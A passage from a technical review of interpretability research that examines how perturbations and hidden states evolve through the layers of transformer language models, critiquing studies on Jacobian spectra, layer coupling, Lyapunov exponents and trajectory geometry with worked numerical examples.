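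The small differences may arise because a matrix has many Schur forms, one for each order in which the software lists the eigenvalues. The matrix left after removing N depends partly on that order. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.4) is already in Schur form with 0.5 first, and setting c = 0 gives a matrix that multiplies (1, 0) by 0.5 and (0, 1) by 0.4. If the software lists 0.4 first, Q changes, and setting c = 0 gives a matrix that multiplies a vector close to (1, 0) by 0.4 and one close to (0, 1) by 0.5.

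The experiment edits averaged matrices and never runs the model with altered layers. For c other than 1, most of the edited matrices could not be the Jacobian of any real-valued network, because they contain complex numbers. For example, the matrix with rows (0, −2) and (0.5, 0) has eigenvalues i and −i, and setting c = 0 turns it into the matrix with rows (0.6i, −0.8) and (0.8, −0.6i), which maps real perturbations to complex ones. The results show how the linear product depends on N, but testing whether the model's predictions depend on N in the same way would require intervening on the model itself.

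### Do only about seven directions survive?

Effective rank can be low even when a matrix doesn't shrink any direction. A matrix with one singular value of 140 and 4,095 ones has an effective rank of 6.7, the same as the figure for Llama. Effective rank therefore cannot support Fernando and Guitchounts's claim that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the output, or their claim that this limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry from the embedding to the next-token scores.

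Effective rank depends only on the ratios between singular values, so it can't show by itself whether a direction is lost. That requires the singular values themselves and a threshold below which a perturbation no longer matters. Llama probably loses some directions, since condition numbers near 10⁶ mean that many layers almost erase at least one, and the singular values of the full product span several orders of magnitude in the trained models. But the number of directions that fall below a useful threshold is unknown and could be a few hundred or nearly all of them.

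A sensible threshold would also account for the final normalisation, which divides by the size of the last hidden state. If the hidden state has grown a hundredfold since the perturbation entered, a perturbation that arrives at its original size has only a hundredth of its original relative effect. The product of the block Jacobians does not include this division, so it measures whether a perturbation has shrunk but not whether it still matters to the output.

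The claim about features has another problem. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes around one input, but features distinguish inputs that may be far apart. For example, a network could give each of 10,000 words its own output and ignore small changes to any word's vector. Its Jacobian would be zero at every word, even though its output distinguishes all 10,000.

### Ridges between classes

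Small image classifiers behave somewhat like this imaginary network. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) measured how the largest singular value of the Jacobian product varies from input to input. They first studied fully connected tanh networks that classify points in a plane as inside or outside a circle. In narrow, deep networks, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent formed a ridge of high values along the circle.

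The ridge arises because a small step across the boundary has to change the output by about one, so the network must stretch that step strongly. Once the stretching is large enough to separate neighbouring training points of opposite classes, more layers do not increase it, and Storm and colleagues found that the largest singular value on the ridge levels off with depth. Because the network has only one distinction to make, the second singular value keeps shrinking exponentially, and the product approaches rank one as layers are added.

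Storm and colleagues found the same pattern in a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons that recognised handwritten digits with 98.88% accuracy. Exponents were small or negative for typical examples of a digit and larger in the regions between digits. The network misclassified inputs with larger exponents more often, and an ensemble of ten networks was less certain about them. When they gradually altered an image of a 9 until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose towards the boundary and then fell.

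Training also centred the distribution of exponents near zero in networks with 8 hidden layers of 50 neurons, whether their initial weights made perturbations shrink, hold steady or grow. Storm and colleagues attribute this to the ridges, which require positive exponents at the boundaries and leave negative ones elsewhere.

Two later studies extend the approach to other classifiers. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) reports that ridges coincide with decision boundaries in networks that replace layers with a continuous flow. Along the boundary, the second exponent is positive in one example, so nearby points separate in every direction, but negative in another. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) defines a spectrum of finite-time exponents, one for each singular value of the Jacobian product, for classifiers whose layers may differ in width.

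Language models may not have these ridges, since their layers have thousands of coordinates. Storm and colleagues found that the ridges fade as layers become wider at a fixed depth, and that a wide network can separate the classes even if its hidden weights stay random and only the readout is trained. Fernando and Guitchounts's product could not reveal ridges even if they existed, because it has a single spectrum for all inputs.

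### Freezing the nonlinearities

The Jacobian in the sections so far acts on perturbations, and multiplying it by the input does not give the output. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* constructs a different matrix that does. In many current models, every nonlinear step multiplies a linear term by a factor that depends on the input. In SiLU the factor is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), in RMSNorm it is the reciprocal of the root mean square, and in attention it is the attention weight. James Golden, the paper's author, runs the model on one text and has the software treat all these factors as constants when it differentiates. The result, the detached Jacobian J⁺, consists of one matrix per input token, and

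y = Σ_i J_i⁺ x_i,

where x_i is the embedding of token i and y is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token.

For SiLU at x = 2, the frozen factor is 0.88 and the ordinary derivative is 1.09. Multiplying the frozen factor by 2 gives SiLU's output, 1.76, while multiplying the derivative by 2 gives 2.18. But the derivative correctly predicts the effect of a small change in x. If x rises from 2 to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, whereas the frozen factor implies a rise of 0.088.

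For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the relative error of the reconstruction is about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit. Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a revised version presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, reduced the error to below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit arithmetic. The construction works in several model families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It requires linear layers without added constants, since a constant would contribute to the output without multiplying any input. Computing all the matrices for eight tokens takes about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B on one GPU. Unlike CAST, which fits one linear map between layers to data from many inputs, the construction gives a separate matrix for each text and is exact for that text up to rounding.

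These matrices are also strongly concentrated in one direction. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. A stable rank of 1.01 means that one direction holds 99% of the matrix's squared norm. The first token in Llama is a marker that opens every text, while in Qwen it is part of the phrase. Golden also computed the map from the input to each successive layer in Llama 3.2 3B. He found that its stable rank falls steadily with depth, while the stable rank of the individual layers has a large peak near the end.

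Fernando and Guitchounts overstate how strongly this agreement shows that the concentration in their own product is real. Stable ranks and effective ranks are not comparable, since the matrix above with an effective rank of 20.9 has a stable rank of 1.4. More importantly, the two matrices contain different terms. The detached Jacobian omits the path through the attention weights, one of the two terms in the derivative of a gated MLP, and the part of RMSNorm's derivative that cancels changes in length, all of which affect how a perturbation travels.

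Many matrices can reproduce the same output exactly. For any input x and output y, the rank-one matrix yxᵀ/|x|² maps x to y. Golden's construction is far less arbitrary than this because it follows the model's own steps, but it still involves choices. In a gated MLP, it freezes the whole gate branch and lets the other branch vary. Freezing the other branch and letting the gate's linear factor vary would reproduce the output equally well, but with a different matrix and probably a different spectrum.

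The detached Jacobian can help explain how the model assembled a particular output, but it cannot show whether a perturbation will grow. Golden notes that the matrix is valid only at the exact input and differs greatly at nearby inputs.

The matrix's leading directions carry recognisable content. For the Marin text, the leading output directions decode to candidate words such as "most" and "first", and the leading input directions decode to words close to those in the prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, the two strongest directions of the map up to each layer begin to turn towards their final positions at layer 11. Golden also took a detached Jacobian from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the hidden states of unrelated prompts. In the three examples shown, the continuation mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. This was a pilot experiment, and it applied the matrix to inputs for which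 the matrix is not exact.

### From a perturbation to a particular word

The Jacobian lens, the method whose averaging Ostrow and colleagues analysed, keeps the true derivative and the full context. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes it as using the derivative of the final hidden state with respect to the hidden state at layer l, averaged over contexts and positions. Each matrix in this average contains the whole path through the later layers, so the lens multiplies the layer Jacobians before averaging, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts averaged them before multiplying.

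Let J̄ be this mean and u_t the vector that reads the score of word t from the final hidden state, including the linear part of the final normalisation. The lens assigns to the word the vector

v_t = J̄ᵀu_t.

A small displacement δ at layer l changes the score, averaged over contexts, by u_tᵀJ̄δ, the inner product of v_t and δ. Among displacements of a given length, the one along v_t therefore raises the score most. A displacement along a leading singular direction instead changes the final hidden state most, regardless of which words' scores rise.

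Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses these vectors to define the J-space, the part of the hidden state that corresponds to words the model could report. According to Anthropic, J-space patterns are smaller than other representations but still affect how Claude performs tasks. For example, the model can use an active "France" pattern to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When Anthropic prevented Claude from using its J-space, the model still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts but lost what the company calls higher-order cognitive functions. The Jacobian is used to find the directions, and these interventions provide the evidence that the directions affect the model's behavior.

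The J-space is also relevant to the claim about seven directions. If J̄ had one singular value of 140 and all the others were 1, multiplying by J̄ᵀ would pull the vectors of most words towards a single line, and the lens would have trouble telling unrelated words apart. The lens can pick out a concept such as France, which suggests that many weaker directions still reach the output in usable form, or that the derivative is less concentrated when it includes context. Claude's Jacobian spectra would show which explanation is correct, and the same calculation on Llama could be compared directly with the figure of 6.7.

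## Comparisons across layers and models: do layers stretch the same directions?

In the random-orientation control of the previous section, OLMo's product of Jacobians lost nearly all its concentration, while Llama's kept much of it. So models differ in how much their layers reinforce one another. Three studies have tried to measure this reinforcement, and their results seem to conflict. Aubry and colleagues found that in more than 30 language models, the layers share singular vectors, and do so more as training goes on. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the directions into which one layer stretches its input are mostly unrelated to the directions the next layer stretches. Farid found that training makes single layers stretch perturbations much more but hardly changes the stretching of the whole stack.

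### Sharing directions and passing them on

Two layers can share their leading input directions and their leading output directions. This differs from forward alignment, where the second layer stretches again what the first has already stretched, so the stretching accumulates.

The matrices B and C from the first section separate the two properties. B sends (0, 1) to (2, 0), and C sends (1, 0) to (0, 2). Let D be the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), which sends (1, 0) to (2, 0). Each matrix sends the direction perpendicular to the input given here to zero. In the table, these matrices are residual Jacobians, so each layer of a 32-layer stack is the identity plus one of them.

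| Residual Jacobians | Do neighbours share singular vectors? | Forward alignment, k = 1 | Largest stretch over 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in every layer | yes | 0 | 64 |
| B and C alternating | no | 1 | 1.8 trillion |
| D in every layer | yes | 1 | 1,850 trillion |

With B in every layer, each layer moves a perturbation into a direction that the next layer's residual Jacobian maps to zero, so the stretch grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of exponentially. Whether shared singular vectors lead to accumulation depends on self-alignment, which is 0 for B and 1 for D. If two layers share their leading directions completely, the forward alignment between them equals either layer's self-alignment.

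### Residual alignment in image networks

Li and Papyan (2023), in *Residual Alignment*, compared the blocks of residual image classifiers, most of them with 16 blocks. They took the leading input directions V_j and output directions U_j of block j and used them to express the residual Jacobian of another block i:

U_jᵀ R_i V_j.

If the two blocks have the same singular vectors, this matrix is diagonal, with the singular values of block i along the diagonal. They compared the top 30 directions of each block in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and saw a distinct diagonal for almost every pair of blocks. The diagonal persisted when they exchanged U_j and V_j, so the output directions also match the input directions. These networks therefore have both properties, like the stack of D's.

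The alignment appeared only with training and only in networks with skip connections. It was stronger when training skipped blocks at random, and the number of aligned directions grew with the number of classes.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also strengthened it, and a simplified model suggests why. Li and Papyan treated the residual Jacobians as free variables and minimised the classification loss plus a penalty on the squares of their entries. For two classes, they proved that at least one optimal solution has residual Jacobians of rank one, all aligned and equally large. The penalty is smaller when many aligned blocks share the stretching. Sixteen blocks that each stretch one direction by 1.1 stretch it 4.6-fold in total, and the squared entries of their residual Jacobians add up to 0.16. A single block would need an entry of 3.6 to stretch it as much, and the square of that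 entry is 12.9.

In a trained network, however, the top singular value of R falls with depth, to roughly 1/i at block i. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the reciprocal of this value rose almost linearly with depth after block 5, with a slope of 0.992. If block i multiplies the hidden state by 1 + 1/i, the state's length grows as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so the state moves in equal steps along a straight line. Li and Papyan observed such paths in their networks.

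This last step requires that R_i applied to the hidden state gives what the block adds. This holds for a network of linear maps and ReLUs (functions that replace negative numbers with zero) without added constants, but not for a pre-norm transformer, whose sublayers have Rh = 0. The pattern of singular values also did not appear in trained language models, where Aubry and colleagues found no consistent relation between top singular values and depth.

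Li and Papyan report alignment both in fully connected networks, which classified only 58.3% of CIFAR-10 and 30.4% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, and in convolutional networks, which reached up to 88.5% and 62.6%. Alignment therefore seems only loosely linked to generalisation, although they present it as something that occurs in models that generalise well.

### Coupling between transformer blocks

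Aubry and colleagues applied the same idea to the residual Jacobians between pairs of tokens in a transformer, with the context in place. For layers l and l′, their coupling matrix is

A = U_l′ᵀ R_l V_l′,

built from the top K singular directions of layer l′. Let S be the diagonal matrix of the K largest singular values of R_l. Their coupling score is

c_K = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / (σ_1 + … + σ_K),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 if the two layers share their top K singular vectors in the same order.

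Depth-wise coupling compares two layers for the same token. Token-wise coupling compares different tokens and has two versions. Self-coupling compares one token's effect on itself with another token's effect on itself. Context coupling compares the effects of one token on two later tokens, or the effects of two earlier tokens on the same later one.

Trained models had coupling matrices with a visible diagonal and small entries elsewhere across blocks 9 to 16, measured at the last token of a prompt about the capital of France. Untrained models showed this pattern only when a block was compared with itself. Self-coupling was also strong in trained models, but context coupling was clear only for some pairs of tokens. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, which have public training checkpoints, average depth-wise coupling rose from step 128 to the end of training at step 143,000 and became strongest between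 nearby layers.

The score is harder to interpret than the pictures, because it isn't zero when two layers are unrelated. In that case A is close to zero if K is much smaller than d, and the score is about

1 − √(σ_1² + … + σ_K²) / (σ_1 + … + σ_K).

The score for unrelated layers is 0.68 when ten singular values are equal and close to 0 when one dominates. A model's coupling could therefore rise merely because its leading singular values became more equal. That probably didn't happen in Pythia, if training affects it as it affects GPT-2. Thakur and Khoury's figures imply that training concentrates the stretching of a GPT-2 block in fewer directions, which would lower the score for unrelated layers. Subtracting the score for randomly rotated singular vectors would settle whether more equal singular values explain the rise in coupling.

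### The correlation with benchmark scores

Aubry and colleagues averaged the depth-wise score over pairs of layers, with K set to a tenth of d, and compared it with each model's average result on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks. A linear fit gave R² = 0.8 with p = 9.99 × 10⁻¹⁰. They do not state how many models the fit includes. The R² and p values together imply about 25, but they list benchmark scores for about 50.

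Those 25 or so models are unlikely to be independent observations. CodeLlama, Orca 2 and Vicuna are all derived from Llama models, for example, and the list includes several sizes of Pythia, Gemma and Qwen. The p-value is calculated as if the models were independent, so it overstates the evidence if related models are similar in both coupling and performance.

The choice of K could create some of the correlation. A model with d = 768 has K = 77, and one with d = 8,192 has K = 819. If the top K singular values were all equal, unrelated layers would score 0.89 in the narrow model and 0.97 in the wide one. Real spectra are not flat, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it gives wider models higher scores, and wider models tend to perform better within a family. Aubry and colleagues found a similar relationship for other fractions of the singular vectors, but this doesn't remove the effect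 because K still grows with width.

They also report that coupling predicts the benchmark score better than parameter count, depth or width does. This is a weak test because size was bound to predict scores poorly in this collection. Phi-2, listed at 2 billion parameters, scores 61.3, while Pythia 12B scores 38.8. The amount of training is a stronger alternative predictor than size, as a comparison of three similarly sized models shows.

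| Model | Training tokens | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | 39.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 51.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 62.4 |

Coupling rises during Pythia's training. If it also rises in other model families, longer training would raise both coupling and benchmark scores, and the two would correlate across models even if coupling contributed nothing to performance. Aubry and colleagues plotted training tokens, size, depth and width against the score one at a time. They did not report a regression that includes both coupling and these variables, or a comparison within families. They also quantised (stored at reduced precision) some models of 7 billion parameters and more to compute the Jacobians, so numerical precision varied with size.

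Their experiment with image transformers shows the same weakness more clearly. They trained three small transformers on CIFAR-10, measured coupling and test accuracy at checkpoints during training, and found R² = 0.93 between the two. But coupling and accuracy both rise over a training run, as do many other quantities, so checkpoints from the same run are bound to show some correlation. The three runs differed in how often training skipped blocks at random. Comparing many such runs at the end of training would be informative, because architecture, data and training length would stay fixed while coupling varied.

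In one measurement, they kept the model fixed and appended "Let's think step by step", a phrase known to help many models reason, to school mathematics problems. Coupling went up in the Llama models and down in Phi-2, while in the Gemma models it rose in some layers and fell in others. They don't report accuracy on the same prompts, so it is unclear whether the answers improved where coupling rose. The correlation across models is a reason to run tests that measure both, but for now it gives little support to the idea that coupling itself makes a model better.

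### Forward alignment in Llama, OLMo and Gemma

Fernando and Guitchounts measured forward alignment between neighbouring layers for the top 64 directions of their mean single-token Jacobians.

| Configuration | Chance level | Full Jacobian J | Residual Jacobian R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| OLMo 3 7B, step 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| OLMo 3 7B, end of pretraining | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.060 |
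| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.025 | 0.016 | – |

For the full Jacobian, all three trained models peak at the last layer, at 0.068 in Llama, 0.106 in OLMo and 0.050 in Gemma. Training has its clearest effect in OLMo's R, where the average is 3.8 times chance and layers 6 to 14 reach 0.09 to 0.15. Llama has no such peak in the middle layers. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that coordination between layers is weak at most, and that layers mainly use the residual stream as a shared workspace.

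The figures look less negligible when converted to numbers of directions. Each perfectly matching direction out of 64 adds 1/64, or 0.016, to the score, so OLMo's average for R is equivalent to about three perfectly matching directions beyond chance, and its middle layers have the equivalent of five to nine. Llama's average is equivalent to a fifth of a direction. A product of many Jacobians can become concentrated if several layers in succession stretch just a few of the same directions, so the difference between the models agrees with the random-orientation control.

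The control also more than doubled the effective rank of Llama's product. This still needs an explanation, because Llama's neighbouring layers match barely better than chance. Forward alignment compares only neighbouring layers, but the skip connection carries layer 5's output to layer 12 as well as to layer 6. Comparing each layer's output directions with the input directions of every later layer would show whether Llama's layers align with layers further ahead.

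R can have low forward alignment and still be strongly coupled. Its self-alignment stays below about 0.20 at every layer, so its forward alignment would be that low even if the layers had identical leading directions. R could be closer to B than to D, with leading directions that recur from layer to layer but that no layer passes on to the next.

For the full Jacobian there is less room. Llama's self-alignment reaches 0.70 at layer 29. If layer 30 had the same leading directions, the forward alignment between them would also be 0.70, but it is close to 0.016. Let s be the self-alignment of layer 29, f its forward alignment with layer 30, and g the overlap between the two layers' leading input directions. Then

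√g ≤ √f + √(1 − s),

which limits g to about 0.45. More than half of the leading input subspace therefore changes from one layer to the next.

This result does not directly contradict Aubry and colleagues, because they left out the skip connection, and adding the identity can change the leading directions. But it does show that Llama's late layers don't have nearly the same mean R, because if they did, adding the identity would give them nearly the same J. Aubry and colleagues suggest that coupling makes a transformer resemble repeated application of one linear map whose residual part has matching input and output directions. In Llama, the low self-alignment of R and the change in J's leading directions both count against this.

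Differences in design may explain part of the remaining discrepancy. Fernando and Guitchounts averaged Jacobians over 1,000 texts and removed the context, whereas Aubry and colleagues computed them for individual prompts with the context present. Layers could share directions that depend on the prompt, and averaging would weaken these. The scores also differ, since coupling requires the individual leading singular vectors to match in order, while forward alignment requires only that two 64-dimensional subspaces overlap.

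### Stretching over Pythia's training

Farid followed the largest singular values through training in the two smallest Pythia models, using eleven checkpoints of the 6-layer Pythia-70M and six of the 12-layer Pythia-160M. Each Jacobian covers a whole context of 16 tokens, so it includes whatever attention moves between them. For layer l with largest singular value σ_l, the relative exponent is

ln σ_l − ln(|h(l+1)| / |h(l)|),

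where |h(l)| is here the length of all the tokens' hidden states taken together. It measures how much faster the most sensitive perturbation grows than the hidden state does. Farid also computed the finite-time Lyapunov exponent of the whole stack, and the ratio

κ = ln σ_max(J_(L−1) ⋯ J_0) / (ln σ_0 + … + ln σ_(L−1)).

In these models, κ is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the direction each layer stretches most is the one the earlier layers have stretched most.

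| Initialisation → end of training | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent per layer | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent per layer | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| κ | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

In Pythia-70M, a relative exponent of 0.75 means that the most sensitive perturbation grows about twice as fast as the hidden state in each layer, and 2.32 means about ten times as fast. The whole-stack exponent changes far less. It stays between 1.11 and 1.18 from step 4,000 onwards, which is less than 3% of the way through training. Over six layers, that stretches a perturbation roughly a thousandfold. If each layer's most stretched direction fed into the next layer's, the trained stack would stretch a perturbation about 100 million times.

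The relative exponent changed differently from layer to layer during training. Before training, it fell with depth, from 1.20 in the first layer of Pythia-70M to 0.53 in the last. By step 128, the last layer's exponent had dropped to 0.22. The exponents then began to rise in all layers and were still rising at the final checkpoint.

κ can fall without any loss of alignment between layers, so its decline during training does not by itself establish Farid's conclusion that the expanding directions of consecutive layers become less aligned. Suppose six layers each double every direction, so that κ is 1 whatever their orientation. Now suppose each layer instead stretches one direction by 20 and still doubles the rest, and none of the directions stretched by 20 feeds into another. The largest stretch of the stack is 20 × 2⁵ = 640, and κ falls to 0.36. No alignment has been lost, because the original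 layers stretched every direction equally. Training concentrates the stretching in GPT-2's blocks, so this plausibly explains at least some of the decline. Measuring forward alignment at the same checkpoints would separate the two explanations.

Farid's interpretation, if it is right, is compatible with the rising coupling that Aubry and colleagues found in larger Pythia models. For example, six identical layers whose residual Jacobian has rows (0, b) and (0, 0), a version of B with adjustable strength, have a coupling of 1 for every b. As b rises from 0.5 to 20, κ falls from 0.80 to 0.27, because each layer stretches more while the stack's gain grows only in proportion to b. Attention can produce a Jacobian of this form when it copies a perturbation from an early token to later ones, because a causal mask prevents the perturbation from returning to the early token.

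Whether trained Pythia models work this way is untested. Farid did not compute coupling, and Aubry and colleagues did not compute κ. The Pythia training curves from Aubry and colleagues also come from models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, over forty times the size of Pythia-160M. Farid's results are preliminary too, since they come from a single-author preprint that used two small models and eight prompts with short contexts. Context length matters because the largest singular value of a whole context tends to grow with it.

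The estimates use only ten rounds of power iteration, which gives values that are too low when many singular values are close together, as they may be before training. If all the others were 80% of the largest, the estimate would be about 10% too low, or 0.1 on the logarithmic scale. This error is small compared with the rise of more than 1.5, so the growth in per-layer stretching is the most secure of these findings. Farid lists repeating the measurement on a model family above a billion parameters as an open problem.

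## Observed paths of hidden states through the layers

Besides computing the layers' Jacobians, researchers record the hidden state after each block and study its trajectory. These measurements are simple, but their values mean little without a baseline. Hidden states also grow with depth, which distorts several of the measurements.

### Measuring a path

The displacement at layer l is v(l) = h(l+1) − h(l). Its length is the speed, and the sum of the speeds is the path length. The turning angle at layer l is the angle between v(l−1) and v(l), and cosine similarity compares the directions of h(l) and h(l+1). A made-up path in two dimensions gives these values:

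| l | h(l) | Length of h(l) | Speed to next state | Cosine similarity with next state | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | – |
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 36.9° |
| 2 | (6, 8) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0° |
| 3 | (12, 16) | 20 | – | – | – |

The path length is 19, and the straight-line distance from start to end is 18.4. The speed doubles between the last two steps, but both steps only lengthen the state without changing its direction. If every state is rescaled to length one, the path stops at layer 1. A pre-norm sublayer depends only on the direction of its input, so the last two steps do not affect what the next sublayer computes.

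Between-group distance compares several paths at the same depth. If the states for "cat" and "dog" are 1 apart, and each is 3 from the states for "car" and "bus", then the mean distance to the other group minus the mean distance within the group is 2. Doubling the length of every state raises this to 4 without changing any direction, so comparing layers requires rescaling the states first.

### What chance produces

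In a random walk, each displacement is independent of the previous one. The cosine between two independent directions in d dimensions is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so at d = 768 most turning angles lie within a few degrees of 90° (1.57 rad).

If the points themselves are independent, the angle is larger. Let a, b and c be successive points with mean zero and squared length q. The inner product of the two displacements is

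(b − a)·(c − b) = b·c − |b|² − a·c + a·b.

In high dimensions the inner products of different points are negligible, so the inner product of the two consecutive displacements reduces to −q. Each displacement has squared length 2q, so the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120° (2.09 rad). The path doubles back because b is the end of one displacement and the start of the next.

Shuffling the order of the layers, a common control, also gives an average turning angle of around 120°, even for a perfectly straight path. If a path visits three points on a line in random order, the second point it visits is at one end two times out of three, and the path then turns by 180°. Otherwise it does not turn, so the average is 120°. A trained model will therefore differ from its shuffled version whenever neighbouring layers have similar states. The skip connection makes this likely with any weights, so an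 untrained model is a more informative control.

### Growing norms and massive activations

Hidden states tend to get longer with depth because each sublayer adds a vector to the state. For example, if each layer adds a perpendicular vector 0.3 times as long as the current state, the length increases by 4.4% per layer, or about fourfold over 32 layers. The speed, meaning the distance the state moves per layer, also rises about fourfold, even though every layer turns the state by the same 17 degrees. The residual Jacobian of a pre-norm sublayer shrinks as the state gets longer, as explained earlier.

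Another distortion comes from massive activations. In many trained language models, a few coordinates out of thousands reach values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. These occur mostly at the first token and sometimes at punctuation marks, and their values hardly depend on the text. They typically appear abruptly in an early block, persist through the middle layers, and shrink near the end.

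One very large coordinate can dominate every Euclidean measure. If two unrelated states have 1,024 coordinates of typical size 1, setting the same coordinate to 1,000 in both raises their cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.999. When the large value appears and later disappears, it adds 2,000 to the path length, while 24 ordinary steps of length 10 add 240. If the value appears in one layer, the path turns by nearly 90° both before and after that step. If it builds up over several layers, the path looks almost straight across those layers. Recomputing a result without the first token or the few largest coordinates shows how much the result depends on them.

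### Continuity and "orbits" in Llama

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the last token's hidden state before every attention and MLP sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B, giving 64 states for each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They found that most units (single coordinates) start small, grow with depth and tend to keep their sign.

They also correlated each unit's value at one sublayer with its value at the next, across passages. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose from there. They find this notable because the architecture gives no coordinate a special role. The skip connection can explain it, since it copies every coordinate forward. If a sublayer adds an uncorrelated value whose standard deviation is s times that of the old value, the correlation is 1/√(1 + s²). This is 0.8 even for s = 0.75, and it rises as the additions shrink relative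 to the state.

The hidden state's speed, meaning the length of its step from one layer to the next, stayed roughly constant in the early layers and rose most steeply in the last third of the model. Fernando and Guitchounts call this acceleration. Cosine similarity between successive states also increased with depth, so the later steps are longer but change the state's direction less. This pattern would be expected if the state's norm were growing. Dividing each speed by the norm would separate real acceleration from growth.

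Growth may also explain a result that puzzled them. In the early layers, the correlation between successive values of a unit rose, but their mutual information, a general measure of dependence, dropped sharply. For Gaussian variables, mutual information is −½ ln(1 − r²), which increases with the correlation r. The paper's printed formula sums probability densities without multiplying by the area that each point represents. If the code does the same, the result falls whenever activations spread out, even if the dependence between successive values stays the same.

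They claim that units trace "unstable periodic orbits". For each unit, they plotted the activation against its rate of change from sublayer to sublayer and counted how many times the curve rotated. The mean was 10.74 rotations over the 64 sublayers, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layer order.

Any fluctuating number traces clockwise loops when its gradient is plotted against its value. While an activation rises, its gradient is positive, so the curve moves right in the upper half of the plot. While it falls, the gradient is negative, so the curve moves left in the lower half.

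A random walk with 64 states and Gaussian steps of equal variance rotates about 11 times by the same count if the gradient is the usual central difference, and about 8 times if it is a forward difference. The walk reverses direction at about 31 of the 62 places where the curve can turn. With the central difference, each reversal is a half-turn, and 85% are clockwise, which leaves a net 22 half-turns, or 11 rotations. The measured 10.74 is therefore close to the central-difference count for a unit with no structure.

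The shuffled control cannot detect this. It gave about zero, presumably because Fernando and Guitchounts moved each activation together with its gradient, which breaks the link between the two and would also remove the rotations of a random walk.

A periodic orbit is a path that returns to its starting state and then repeats. It is unstable if nearby paths move away from it. In a model whose rule changes at every layer, returning to an earlier state would not make the path repeat. The study does not test whether the plotted paths return to their starting states or whether nearby paths move away from them.

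### Bundles of paths in GPT-2

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token passages and followed the hidden state of each passage's last token through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium (d = 1,024). The paths formed a bundle, whereas paths in unrelated directions would have filled the space. They shared a common average route, with limited variation around it, and moved away from the origin by similar amounts.

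Sarfati and colleagues counted the dimensions that matter by projecting the hidden states after every layer onto the K strongest directions of all the hidden states at that layer, then letting the model continue. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities moved from their true values. This error grew slowly as K fell from 1,024 to 256. At 256, it was about 10% of the difference between unrelated passages. They conclude that the paths lie on a curved surface of about 256 dimensions. The directions rotate from layer to layer, so the paths as a whole still need all 1,024 dimensions.

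The figure of 256 depends on how much error one accepts, but it is a useful comparison for the claim, discussed in the section on measured products, that only about seven directions of Llama's hidden state survive to the output. Keeping most of GPT-2 medium's predictions intact apparently takes a few hundred directions at each layer. However, the two figures come from different models, and effective rank measures how unevenly small changes grow, while this test removes actual differences between texts.

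Sequences of random tokens followed a route similar to the common one for real text, although a linear classifier could separate the two groups' hidden states at every layer. The model therefore applies much of the same displacement to almost any input, and the differences between texts lie in the variation around it.

Training creates this route. With random weights, the paths in the plots were straight and nearly parallel. When Sarfati and colleagues reset only layers 13 to 24, the paths stopped at their position after layer 12 and spread out only a little. This is probably because freshly initialised layers add vectors that are small compared with the hidden state, which the trained layers have already made long by layer 12.

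Sarfati and colleagues also fitted a stochastic model in which the paths rotate and stretch together from layer to layer, and each path receives Gaussian noise that grows exponentially with depth. The same description worked for Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, except in the first layers and, for Mistral and Llama 3.2, the last layer. They suspect that fine-tuning caused these exceptions but did not test this.

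### Do reasoning prompts bend the path?

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, asked whether the shape of a path depends on the task. They used 150 prompts in five families of 30 and three models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. For prompts of more than one token, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens at each layer and followed the average. These are the mean turning angles in radians:

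| Prompt family | Example | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical variants | "a small cat" | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Single words | "eagle" | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Ambiguous words in context | "The bat flew at night" | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Analogies | "hot is to cold as fast is to" | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Multi-step reasoning | "All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins" | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

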